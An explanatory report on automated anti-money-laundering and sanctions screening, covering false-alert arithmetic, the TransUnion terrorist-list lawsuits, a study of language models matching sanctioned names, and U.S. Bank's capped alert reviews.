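# Automated Financial Crime Monitoring and Its Lessons for AI Enforcement

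## How a bank's systems turn a payment into an alert, a report or a closed account

In automated financial crime monitoring, banks and other financial firms use software to find customers who may be laundering money, financing terrorism or breaking sanctions. Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through accounts, companies or purchases until the money looks legitimate. The two main kinds of software are transaction monitoring and sanctions screening. Transaction monitoring checks customers' payments against rules or a statistical model and raises an alert about unusual ones. Sanctions screening compares the names of customers and payees with government lists of people and firms it is illegal to deal with. A person or another program then reviews each alert. Most alerts lead to no action, but sometimes the bank asks the customer questions, sends the authorities a confidential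 report, freezes a payment or closes the account.

Banks have run these systems for more than twenty years, and on a large scale. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study of 19 large US banks by their trade group, the Bank Policy Institute, counted more than 14,000 staff and about $2.4 billion of spending on anti-money-laundering compliance. Few other fields have used machines to flag members of the public for so long, so the banks' experience is relevant to newer AI systems that flag, block or penalise people.

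### Why banks must watch their customers

Banks' duty to monitor and report transactions starts with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989. FATF cannot pass laws, but its 40 Recommendations set minimum standards that governments write into national law. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), which draws on 63 interviews with people in banking, regulation and policing, explains the two that matter most here. Under Recommendation 10, banks should check that a customer's transactions fit what they know about that customer. Under Recommendation 20, they should report promptly when they suspect that funds come from crime or relate to terrorism. The report goes to the national financial intelligence unit, a government office that passes some of what it receives to investigators.

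A bank can often tell whether a payment is out of character, because it knows its customers. It has a much weaker idea of what laundering looks like in payment data. Redhead found that banks mostly use software to look for criminal patterns anyway, although only about a fifth of the 24 jurisdictions he sampled legally require this. He thinks this choice is a likely root cause of the high error rates.

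In the United States, the duty rests on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau and the country's financial intelligence unit, administers the act. According to the history section of FinCEN's April 2026 proposed rule, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs*, a 1992 law let the Treasury set minimum standards for compliance programmes, covering internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made such programmes mandatory. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, banks must generally report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, and must also report cash deposits above $10,000 whether or not they look suspicious.

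European Union law follows the same FATF pattern. A 2015 directive requires banks to monitor customers, report suspicions to the national unit and keep the reports secret. A directly binding regulation is due to take over in July 2027. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority, a new EU supervisor in Frankfurt, will directly oversee a selected group of firms from 2028, as Irwin (2026) notes in *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator's problem*.

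Most of these laws let banks choose how to monitor payments. Redhead names Mexico and Norway as exceptions that require automated monitoring. But according to FATF guidance, software may be the only realistic way to monitor a large volume of payments, and a bank with millions of customers has little choice about using it.

### One payment, from deposit to closure

In an invented example, the owner of a café in Ohio deposits $9,000 in cash on each of three successive days, then wires $26,000 to a firm in Turkey. Her bank doesn't know that the cash came from a good festival week or that the wire is for a second-hand coffee roaster.

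The bank first assessed her long before the payment. When she opened the account, staff recorded her line of business, her expected turnover and the countries she would deal with, and a formula written by the compliance department turned her answers into a risk rating. The bank does not tell her the rating, but it affects every later step, because a higher rating brings closer monitoring, often through lower thresholds. The banks that answered this part of the Bank Policy Institute's survey had about 2.36 million "high risk" customers in 2017, and at the median bank roughly 6% of them became the subject of a report. On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for this stage. The FDIC (2026), a US bank supervisor, welcomed them as freeing banks to concentrate on the greatest threats.

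At the end of the day, week or month, the bank's payment systems send a batch of transactions to the monitoring software. Most of this software uses rules, each of which specifies a pattern, such as repeated cash deposits just under a round figure, and the amount or frequency that triggers an alert. Splitting deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold is a crime in the United States, known as structuring, and it accounted for 18% of alerts at the banks that sorted theirs by type. Other software compares customers with their own past behaviour or with similar customers. The café owner's deposits trigger a structuring rule, and the quick transfer abroad triggers a second rule.

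Compliance and technology staff choose these rules and thresholds, usually on top of a bought product. ACAMS's *Global AML Insight Series* (2010), a survey of some 50 institutions by the professional association and the accountants Ernst & Young, found that 64% had bought their system from a vendor and 70% thought a bought system would be more credible with regulators. Choosing the settings involves a good deal of guesswork. One specialist told Redhead it could feel like "a shot in the dark", because police and financial intelligence units rarely tell banks what criminal payments look like. The bank tells the customer nothing at this point, and her money has normally left already. FATF's rule requires the bank to file a report but not to stop the payment, although a few newer firms do hold payments while they investigate.

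Next, a first-level reviewer looks at the alert, still without the café owner's knowledge, and either closes it or passes it to a higher level. Large banks often hire new graduates in low-cost countries for this work. A former investigator described it to Redhead as "like drinking from a fire hose", with managers watching volume and throughput. Some banks also use machine learning to rank alerts by how closely they resemble past ones, and in some cases the software closes those it classifies as false.

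If the first reviewer is unsure, the alert goes to an investigator, who reads the account history, searches the internet and may write to the customer or to another bank. The customer might first learn that something is wrong from this message, though it will probably read as a routine request for an invoice. If her answer does not settle the matter, the file goes to a third level of more experienced staff, many with a background in policing or intelligence, who work in the country where the bank would file a report. They can close the case, ask the customer due diligence team to review her as a client, or recommend a report.

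The bank's reporting officer makes the final decision to file a report, which in the United States is called a suspicious activity report. The bank must file within 30 days of detecting the facts behind it, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* cites a bank survey that found that each report takes 21.41 hours on average, ten times the government's estimate. Once filed, the report enters a FinCEN database that investigators can search, and the bank typically hears nothing more about it, the American Bankers Association says.

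The bank decides separately whether to close the account. US law does not require a bank to close an account because it has filed a report, but if the activity continues, the bank should file again after each further 90 days of it. Keeping the café owner could therefore take days of skilled work every year, while closing her account would lose the bank only one small customer. That difference can push the bank towards closure without any rule requiring it. The bank then sends her a letter with a date by which to move her money.

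The letter may not mention the report, because the tipping-off rule forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them. A real launderer who knew could move the money or destroy evidence. The rule exists in some form in every country that follows FATF, and many banks have read it broadly and explained nothing. On 2 September 2026, US regulators tried to correct that reading in FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). The law bars banks from disclosing the report or anything that would reveal its existence, but they may discuss the underlying transactions. A bank may say that it closed an account because of suspected fraud, and it may ask where money came from. However, the statement does not require banks to explain, and the rule still makes a closure hard to contest.

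### What each mistake costs the bank

A reviewer reading the café owner's file can make two mistakes. One is to clear a launderer, which regulators punish heavily. On 3 August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, a brokerage, $125 million for wilful breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act. The firm had paid $14.5 million in an earlier case, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Duff and Phelps, a consulting firm cited by Redhead, linked 22% of regulatory fines in the United States, Europe and Asia-Pacific between 2015 and 2020 to failures in monitoring and reporting. FinCEN has also fined banks for capping alerts at the number their staff could handle.

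The other mistake is to report an innocent person, and banks face almost no penalty for it. The Bank Secrecy Act shields a bank from civil liability to the customer for filing a report, and the customer will probably never know about it. Discrimination law can reach a bank whose rules fall more heavily on one group, and an executive order of August 2025 told US regulators to look for banks that had dropped customers over politics or religion. Neither is enforced like the rules on missed crime, which supervisors check in regular examinations and back with fines.

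Baer (2017), in *Greg Baer Testimony*, told the US House of Representatives on behalf of the bank lobby that compliance officers have "powerful incentives" to raise as many alerts and file as many reports as they can. He had an interest in lighter rules, but banks' own descriptions of their practice agree with him. The Wolfsberg Group's *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, from an association of large international banks, says that members file a report when a pattern has set off an alert and they cannot fully verify that the payments were legitimate, and that the threshold for filing has fallen over time. The industry calls such filings defensive reports. Under that standard, a bank can report the café owner because it could not verify her payments, even though it may never have asked her about them.

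Cost pushes banks the other way at an earlier stage. One vendor's specialist told Redhead that over 90% of an alert's cost comes from handling it, so banks have a strong reason to want fewer alerts. They are under pressure to keep the number of alerts down, but also to file a report when in doubt once an alert has reached an investigator.

US regulators have started to reduce the consequences for banks of missing a case. Guidance issued in October 2025 says banks need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* covers this change and a Treasury official's complaint about hours lost to paperwork on such decisions. FinCEN's *Key Changes Program NPRM* (2026), a summary of the April proposal, says banks would have more discretion to move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk areas. A parallel Federal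 Reserve proposal would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures. Both were still proposals in late October 2026. They may well reduce defensive reporting, but they add no consequences for wrong flags.

### Why most alerts are false

A false alert is an alert about someone who has done nothing the system is meant to catch. The false-alert share is the fraction of alerts that are false. The false positive rate is the fraction of innocent customers, or innocent payments, that the system flags. Banks and vendors often say "false positive rate" when they mean the false-alert share, but the two are very different when crime is rare.

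Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Its system flags 80% of the launderers and 2% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launderers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Other customers | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| All customers | 20,780 | 979,220 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 20,780 alerts, 19,980, or 96%, are false. Yet 98% of innocent customers are never flagged. Both figures describe the same system, so a critic or a salesman can cite whichever supports their case.

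If *p* is the proportion of launderers, *s* the share of them that the system catches, and *f* the false positive rate, then the number of false alerts for each true one is (*f* / *s*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*. Here that is 0.025 × 999, or about 25. The 999 reflects how rare launderers are, so better software can't change it. Halving the false positive rate to 1% would leave 9,990 false alerts against the same 800 true ones, so about 93% of alerts would still be false. If the system caught every launderer but still flagged 2% of other customers, 95% of alerts would be false. To make half the alerts true, the bank would have to flag no more than about one innocent customer in 1,250.

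Human referrals are less affected by this. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60% of the cases raised by branch staff end in a report, because the staff have already applied some common sense. In the formula, *p* is much higher for these cases.

The inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows how many bank customers launder money. The example also assumes that the system runs only once. If the 2% were a monthly rate and flags fell at random, about 22% of innocent customers would be flagged at least once within a year. In practice, flags are not random. A café that banks its takings in cash will trip the same rule month after month, while a salaried customer may never trip any, so a modest average rate can still place a heavy burden on a few people.

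### Where the 95% figure comes from

Almost every account of this subject says that 90 to 95% of alerts are "false positives". Irwin, who works for a company that sells screening software, calls 95% the industry's "dirty secret benchmark" and gives no source. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper on Columbia University's website, puts the average at 90 to 95%. Redhead researched the figure more thoroughly, using four consultancies' publications and his own interviews, and still arrived at a wide range of 70 to 95%. In the older ACAMS survey, compliance officers estimated what share of their alerts were "productive", meaning worth investigating, whatever the investigation found. Their estimates averaged 24%, though more than half said 10% or less.

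The Bank Policy Institute's study is the best primary source because it is based on counts. The 19 banks it covered reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, a report yield (the fraction of reviewed cases that end in a report) of about 4%.

These data are decent evidence for the rough size of the number but poor evidence for anything finer. They cover one year at large US banks, and the trade group that gathered them was arguing that the system wastes effort. Dividing total reports by total alerts is also crude, because a single report can draw on several alerts. If the average report drew on three, 12% of alerts would have contributed to one. Other reports start with a branch employee and involve no software, which lowers the true share of alerts that lead to a report. That share also varies by type of business. In Ernst & Young figures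 that Redhead quotes, 14% of alerts in retail banking led to a report, against 5% for corporate clients, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. For an ordinary customer's account, then, 95% may overstate the share of alerts that lead to no report.

When banks call an alert "false", they mean that an investigator dismissed it or, in looser usage, that no report followed. Neither proves the customer innocent. A bank that sees only one link in a chain of transfers may close an alert on a competent launderer. As one specialist told Redhead, with fraud the customer rings up to complain, but "launderers don't leave a calling card". Nor does a report prove guilt, since many are defensive. Among the banks that kept records, a median of 4% of reports led to any follow-up inquiry from law enforcement, but a lack of follow-up may only mean that nobody had time to read the report. GAO has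 found that US agencies do not consistently track the outcomes of their efforts against illicit finance. The 95% figure therefore measures how often banks reject their own software's alerts. The true share of false alerts is unknown, and could be somewhat lower than 95% or, if most reports concern innocent customers, higher.

### Four questions to ask of any flagging system

Whether a system like this treats people acceptably depends on a few facts that its operators seldom publish together, including how often it is wrong and whom its errors affect. Judging how often it is wrong requires the false positive rate as well as the share of alerts that are false, an account of how anyone established the truth, and a check on what the system misses. The café owner's trouble began with a rule about cash, and a rule that never mentions nationality or religion can still single out people who share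 one.

A flagged customer may not find out about the flag, learn the reason for it or reach someone who can reverse the decision. She is worst off when the flag leads the bank to close her account and the reason is kept secret. The bank's own reviewers and the supervisors above them are supposed to catch the system's mistakes. But even a procedure that requires human review at three levels can be review in name only, if the reviewers skip cases, rush them or cannot change the outcome.

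## Matching names to sanctions lists: TransUnion's terrorist-list alerts

The hard part of sanctions screening is telling whether a customer with a listed name is the listed person. Otherwise it looks easier than transaction monitoring, because governments publish the names of the people and firms they have sanctioned, whereas a bank searching for launderers has to guess what their payments look like. The main US list comes from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) and includes terrorists and drug traffickers. For years TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, flagged people without checking whether they were the ones on the list, and the resulting lawsuits left an unusually full record of what happened to the people it flagged.

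### How software compares two names

The simplest method is exact matching. The software puts both names into the same format, for instance by removing capitals and punctuation, and raises an alert only if they are identical. It therefore misses a match when the names differ by a typing error or a variant spelling. For this reason, screening systems often use fuzzy matching, which gives each pair of names a similarity score and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold.

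A common way to score names is by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Cortez and Cortes, two surnames from a real false alert, differ by one substitution. Dividing that distance by the length of the longer name, six letters here, gives a similarity score of 100 × (1 − 1/6), or about 83. The software would raise an alert at a threshold of 80 but not at 85.

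The table shows three more pairs scored in the same way. Allen and Hatfield (2025) used the two address pairs as test cases in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a study at the Federal Reserve Board.

| Pair | Edits | Characters in longer string | Score | What the pair really is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortez / Cortes | 1 | 6 | 83 | Two different people |
| Mohammed / Muhammad | 2 | 8 | 75 | Two spellings of one Arabic name |
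| 20 Rue Auguste Vacquerie / 22 Rue Auguste Vauquelin | 4 | 24 | 83 | Two different addresses |
| 20 Rue Auguste Vacquerie / 20 Rue A. Vacquerie | 6 | 24 | 75 | One address |

At a threshold of 80, the software gets all four pairs wrong. No threshold would get all four right, because the two pairs it should ignore score higher than the two it should flag. Edit distance measures how similar two strings look, which is only loosely related to whether they refer to the same thing.

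Comparing whole names causes a further problem. The listed woman in the Cortez case was Sandra Cortes Quintero. Changing "Sandra Cortez" to her name takes ten edits over 22 characters, for a score of only 55. Other fuzzy methods try to handle such cases. Token sort alphabetizes the words before comparing them, so it does not matter whether the surname comes first. Token set gives extra weight to the words two names share, so an additional surname lowers the score less. Jaro-Winkler counts matching characters and favours those at the start. OFAC's public search tool combines edit distance and Jaro-Winkler with a method that compares how names sound. These methods all catch more variants of a listed name, but they can also flag more people who are not on the list.

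### Why some names collide more than others

The number of innocent people who share a listed name depends on how common the name is. Suppose that in a community of 10 million, one person in 100 has a certain surname and one in 200 has a certain first name. If the two are independent, about 500 people have both. If only one in 10,000 had the surname, about five people would have both names.

Name matching produces more false alerts for a group that shares few surnames when many of those surnames are on the list. The UC Berkeley Center for Consumer Law and Economic Justice (2021) made this argument in a court brief supporting the consumers whom TransUnion flagged. It cited 2010 census figures in which 26 surnames covered a quarter of Hispanic Americans, with similar clustering among Asian and Black Americans. It also said that Hispanic surnames dominated OFAC's list and that nearly a quarter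 of the people on it came from Mexico, Venezuela or Colombia. The Center was arguing for one side, and it inferred the effect from surname frequencies without counting who had been flagged, but its reasoning is sound. The affected groups will change as governments sanction new targets. By 2025, Allen and Hatfield named Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi as the most common original languages on OFAC's lists.

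Names from those languages are also harder to match because they have to be transliterated into the Latin alphabet. One Arabic name can have half a dozen English spellings, so a bank that wants to catch them all must set a low match threshold, which also brings in other people's names. Chinese names have the opposite problem. Names written with different characters can have the same Latin spelling, which makes even an exact match weak evidence.

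Comparing birth dates rules out most of these false matches. Adults' birth dates are spread over some 60 years, or about 22,000 days, so there is only about a 2% chance that any of the 500 namesakes in the example shares the listed person's full date. The year alone would reduce the 500 to about eight. An address also helps, although people move. Some list entries have incomplete birth dates, and a sanctioned person may lie about his. Still, a clear mismatch is a good reason for a person to review the match before anyone refuses the customer.

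### TransUnion's first warning

In 2002 TransUnion began selling an add-on to its credit reports that warned lenders, landlords and car dealers if an applicant's name was on OFAC's list. An outside company, Accuity, supplied the software, which compared only first and last names. For other public records, such as tax liens and bankruptcies, TransUnion required at least one more identifier before adding an entry to someone's report. According to *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), a Ninth Circuit ruling, the sanctions list was the only data TransUnion matched by name alone. TransUnion had decided that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy, did not cover the alerts because Accuity stored the list.

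Sandra Cortez, a Chicago woman aged 60 or 61, discovered the product in March 2005, when she tried to buy a car in Colorado. Her credit score was excellent, at about 760, but TransUnion's report to the dealer gave her name as a match for Sandra Cortes Quintero, who was 27 years younger. The Third Circuit's *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2010) recounts that staff kept Cortez waiting for hours and told her they would have to check with the FBI. They sold her the car that evening.

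Getting the alert removed was harder. Cortez contacted TransUnion four times, and its staff told her that her report contained no alert, which was true only of the version TransUnion gave to consumers. In one reply, TransUnion warned that it would treat her request as "frivolous" unless she named the account she was disputing, though she was not disputing an account. A landlord who checked her report in June 2006 still received the alerts. Cortez could contest the alert only because the dealer had given her a copy of its report.

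A jury awarded Cortez $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive damages to $100,000. The jurors added a handwritten note urging TransUnion to revamp its business practices, and the appeals court called TransUnion's failure to compare available birth dates "reprehensible". In October 2010, OFAC wrote to TransUnion, warning that a product without "rudimentary checks" could harm innocent consumers.

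In November 2010 TransUnion changed "match" to "potential match" in its alerts and began to require identical first and last names, but it still did not compare birth dates. According to the Ninth Circuit, the matching changes cut the false positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. Even at the lower rate, nearly all the alerts would be false, because listed people are even rarer than launderers. TransUnion had no data to show that any alert it sold had ever been correct. Exact matching also misses a listed person who spells his name slightly differently.

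### Sergio Ramirez at the car dealership

The new rule would have prevented the alert on Cortez, but it did not help people whose names were identical to listed ones. On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez and his wife went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the couple had agreed a price for a Nissan Maxima when the dealer ran a credit check. TransUnion's report carried an OFAC alert against his name. A salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife bought it in her own name.

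The credit report contained enough information to clear Ramirez. It gave his birth year, 1976, and his middle initial, L. It also listed the two men the software had matched to him, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. Neither man's birth date or middle initial matched his. The salesman could have seen this by reading the page, but he refused to check further. Merchants who deal with a listed person can face harsh fines, so refusing was the safe choice for him.

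When Ramirez called TransUnion, its staff told him repeatedly that his report carried no OFAC alert. He asked for a copy, and on 28 February the company sent his credit file without the alert, along with a summary of his legal rights. On 1 March it sent a separate letter, "as a courtesy", telling him that his name was a potential match to the OFAC list. The letter did not include the summary of rights or explain how to dispute the match. Ramirez had thought after the first mailing that the problem might be over, but after the second he consulted a lawyer and cancelled a family trip to Mexico. TransUnion removed the alert after he wrote to the company on the lawyer's advice.

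Ramirez sued in February 2012 on behalf of everyone who had received a similar letter between 1 January and 26 July 2011. The 8,185 class members had all asked for a copy of their file. The class excluded anyone with a false alert who never asked, so the number of people flagged was probably larger. Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 members to potential creditors during that period.

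The jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the law by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy, leaving the alerts out of the files consumers requested, and omitting the summary of rights. It awarded each member $984.22 in statutory damages, which a claimant can collect without proving a loss, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit reduced the total from more than $60 million to about $40 million.

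### Why only 1,853 people could claim damages

In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that most of the class had no right to that money. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, and the majority read it to mean that anyone who sues must have suffered a concrete harm, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. Congress can create a right to sue, but a breach of the statute alone does not meet that requirement.

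The 1,853 people whose reports went to creditors met this test. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared their harm to defamation, a false statement to others that damages a person's reputation. TransUnion argued that "potential match" was literally true. The Court rejected this argument because being labelled a potential terrorist was close enough to being labelled a terrorist.

The other 6,332 class members, whose alerts had not been sent to a creditor, lost. Kavanaugh compared their files to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer, which harms nobody. Their lawyers argued that the alerts could have gone out to a creditor at any time. The Court replied that a risk of future harm may justify an order to prevent it but does not by itself justify damages. It gave the example of a woman who gets home safely after a reckless driver swerves behind her, and who therefore has nothing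 to sue over. There was also no evidence that these class members knew about the alerts, and many would have first learned of their injury when they received compensation. Only Ramirez could recover on the claims about the two mailings, because nobody had shown that any other class member opened the envelopes.

This leaves someone wrongly flagged in an unused file with little recourse in federal court. She can ask for an order to correct the file if disclosure is likely and imminent, but only if she knows about the alert. She cannot claim damages, even if the firm knew its method was faulty. If she later loses a loan or a purchase because of the flag, she can sue over that concrete harm, but by then it is too late to prevent it. The majority also treated the class members' ignorance of the alerts as a reason to doubt that they had suffered, which gives an advantage to firms that keep their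 flags secret. Bank customers, too, rarely know they have been flagged.

Justice Thomas wrote the main dissent, joined by Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan. He argued that courts have long heard claims for breach of a duty owed to a particular person without requiring proof of loss, and that a credit bureau owes each consumer a duty of accuracy. Even if risk was the right test, he thought the risk here was high enough, because false alerts about nearly a quarter of the class went to creditors within seven months. He also noted that the ruling binds only federal courts, so people in the position of the 6,332 class members may still be able to sue in state courts. Kagan argued in a separate dissent that it was not speculative to expect a company that sells credit reports to sell one.

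The dissenters had the stronger argument about risk. The plaintiffs' claims covered 46 months, but the agreed figures covered only seven. If creditors had kept requesting reports at the same rate and at random, TransUnion would have sent reports on about four in five class members over the full period. The true share could have been lower, since some people apply for credit far more often than others. The majority called the argument about the longer period "serious" but rejected it for lack of proof, noting that the plaintiffs' lawyers could have contacted the class members and asked. That is a fair criticism of how the lawyers ran the case, but the missing evidence doesn't show that the risk was small.

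### Can language models match names better?

TransUnion's method was crude even for its time. Allen and Hatfield tested whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could improve on good fuzzy matching. They took 260 names of organisations and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists as of March 2025. They paired each one with an identical copy, a random entry, a plausible rewriting, such as "Havin Bank Ltd" for "Havin Bank Limited", and a similar string for something else, such as "Haven Banking Co." They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help write the close variants, which they reviewed in small batches. This produced 2,756 pairs, half of them true matches.

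Eight other models, a larger and a smaller one from each of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Mistral and Amazon's Nova families, then scored each pair from 0 to 100. Allen and Hatfield compared the models with edit distance, Jaro-Winkler, token sort, token set and a "weighted ratio" that chooses among several fuzzy methods according to the length of the strings. They standardised the text for the fuzzy methods, for example by changing "ltd" to "limited". They counted a pair as a match if its score reached a threshold, and tried thresholds from 80 to 95.

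Compared with the weighted ratio, the best of the fuzzy methods, the larger language models made 92% fewer false matches on average and found 11% more true ones. The smaller models made 80% fewer false matches and found about as many true ones. The language models' scores clustered near 0 and 100, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered, whereas the fuzzy methods tended to give high scores to true and false matches alike. On raw text, the language models found 40% more true matches than the average fuzzy method. Standardising the text cut that lead to about 17%, so part of it came from handling simple text conventions, but the models kept their advantage on false matches.

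The larger models, however, took about 180 seconds for 400 comparisons, more than 10,000 times as long as the fuzzy methods, which took about seven milliseconds. At 0.45 seconds per comparison, checking one payee against 10,000 list entries in sequence would take 75 minutes.

Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade that uses the slow models only for doubtful cases. The system first checks for an exact match, which scores 100. Otherwise it calculates the weighted ratio. Results below 45 become 0, results above 98 become 100, and only the pairs in between go to a language model. This cut the average time for the larger models to 99 seconds, or 49 with the fastest one, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the researchers chose these limits by looking at their own test results. A bank would have to find its own, and any true match below the lower limit would get a 0 without further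 review.

The test is weaker evidence about live screening than the 92% figure suggests. Half of its pairs were true matches, whereas almost none are in a bank. If the same gains carried over, a system that raised 1,000 false alerts for each true one would still raise about 72 false ones. The fuzzy methods and the language models also compared only one pair at a time and never searched a full list. A language model helped write the difficult variants, which may have made them easy for other language models, although using a different model for the scoring reduces that concern.

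Allen and Hatfield also left out the names of individuals, because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic transliterations of them, and judging those was beyond the study's scope. The entries came from ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States), which they chose partly because they could check the languages. The test therefore did not measure whether errors fall more heavily on people with Arabic, Russian or Chinese names. Its closest finding was that models from Mistral, a French company, did slightly better on entries from countries where English is not the main language.

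Better string comparison would not have helped Ramirez either, because he needed someone to compare the birth dates. TransUnion compared first and last names, and his matched exactly, so the cascade would have given him a score of 100 at its first step without using a language model.

### What Dutch supervisors found in live systems

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, has tested the screening systems that firms use. DNB's *Sanctions Act examinations* describes an earlier examination of customer and transaction screening at 31 banks and payment institutions. In 2022 DNB found that systems at a number of such firms were not working adequately, and the firms had to fix them.

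In 2025 DNB ran test data through the systems of 59 institutions: 21 banks, 20 trust offices (which set up and manage companies for clients), 10 insurers and 8 payment institutions. Three years after the first warnings, 15 of them still had something to fix and are now making repairs, according to DNB's *Integrity Supervision in Focus 2026* (2026). DNB judged that systems at banks and payment institutions had clearly become more effective since the earlier examination. Firms were also testing their systems more often and talking more to their suppliers about the settings.

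Name screening can miss a sanctioned person who pays through somebody else, and such tests do not detect this. DNB has seen a marked rise since 2022 in payments from countries with a high risk of sanctions evasion, but could not establish from its payment data that evasion had taken place.

DNB set out to test the systems' efficiency as well as their effectiveness, and efficiency ought to include how many needless alerts they raise. But it published no false-alert figures from the 2025 examination and no breakdown by the origin of the names.

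## Alerts no one reviewed: U.S. Bank and Merrill Lynch

Unlike TransUnion, which passed unchecked alerts to car dealers, U.S. Bank and the brokerage Merrill Lynch took no action on alerts that no one had checked. Both firms' monitoring software flagged more activity than their staff reviewed. Both firms also sampled some of the activity they were skipping and found that much of it would have led to a suspicious activity report if someone had reviewed it.

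The evidence comes from settlements with regulators who were looking for missed crime, so it contains little about innocent people who were flagged. It is stronger for U.S. Bank because its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, admitted to a detailed account of what its staff had done, while Merrill Lynch settled without admitting the findings.

### How U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, began monitoring transactions in 2004 with SearchSpace, a system it had bought. The *Statement of Facts* of the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which U.S. Bancorp accepted as accurate, describes the system's two tools. One, the "Security Blanket", scored each transaction monthly on how unusual it was for that customer. The other, a set of rules the bank called queries, looked for particular suspicious patterns.

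The bank followed the vendor's advice and set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month. A cut-off score would instead have flagged every transaction above a given level of risk. With a fixed number, a transaction's chance of review depends on what else happened that month, and as a bank grows, transactions as suspicious as those it once flagged stop raising alerts. U.S. Bank cut the monthly number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. Its staff usually justified the cuts in writing as a way to concentrate on the queries, which found more suspicious activity.

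The bank then limited the queries too. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) found that the bank ran 22 queries and capped the six that raised the most alerts. An employee wrote in notes that the limits were increasingly "based solely on staffing levels" and called this a risk. The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and still only about 30 in 2012, when it had more than $340 billion in assets.

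Under a separate rule, once a query had raised an alert on an account, no query could raise another on it for 90 days. Some such limit is sensible for cash businesses such as the café, but U.S. Bank applied the rule however suspicious the new activity looked, and even if the earlier alert had ended in a report. A 2013 review of just three queries estimated that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

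For several wire transfer queries, staff chose which alerts to investigate, a process they called triage. In June 2013 these queries flagged more than 57,000 customers, some of whom may have appeared twice, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100. It had no written procedure for choosing which alerts to investigate until its supervisor asked for one in April 2014.

Lack of staff also blocked a proposal to review customers whose records a grand jury had requested. In July 2010, employees designed a database for this purpose that would track subpoenas and other legal demands. They expected it to produce 340 alerts a month. The officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work replied that this was "not practical" until there were staff to handle the alerts.

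His successor, who arrived in July 2012, ordered an end to the fixed number of Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced the fixed number with cut-off scores, which staff had chosen to reproduce the old limit, though they looked like the risk-based method that regulators wanted. The system kept raising 380 to 610 alerts a month, and the caps on queries stayed until 2014.

### The tests below the line

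U.S. Bank knew what it was missing because it had been running below-threshold tests since at least 2007. In these tests, staff investigate a sample of cases that scored just under the cut-off as if they had been alerts, then calculate the sample's report yield. If the yield is close to zero, the cut-off is probably reasonable. If it is as high as the yield above the cut-off, the bank is ignoring cases as suspicious as the ones it investigates.

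By October 2009 staff had tested 47 cases that fell less than 10% outside the limits, and 17 of them had led to reports. The anti-money-laundering officer told the chief compliance officer the rate was 26%, but the correct figure was 36%. If the sample was random, the rate among all such cases was probably between 24% and 50%. The anti-money-laundering officer also warned that his staff were "stretched dangerously thin", and that a regulator could easily argue that the bank should review more alerts. Reports were on course to be 47% higher than in 2007 and inquiries from law enforcement 123% higher, with only 15.6% more staff. He asked for a meeting about staffing but got no reply. He wrote again the following April, and several months later the bank hired two investigators.

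The results did not improve. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests reported yields of 30 to 80% for the four queries they covered, and FinCEN puts the average for that year at 50%. Across all alerts at large US banks in 2017, the yield was about 4%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the bank tested only a few queries and chose the cases closest to the cutoff. Even so, half is a high share for cases that nobody would normally have opened.

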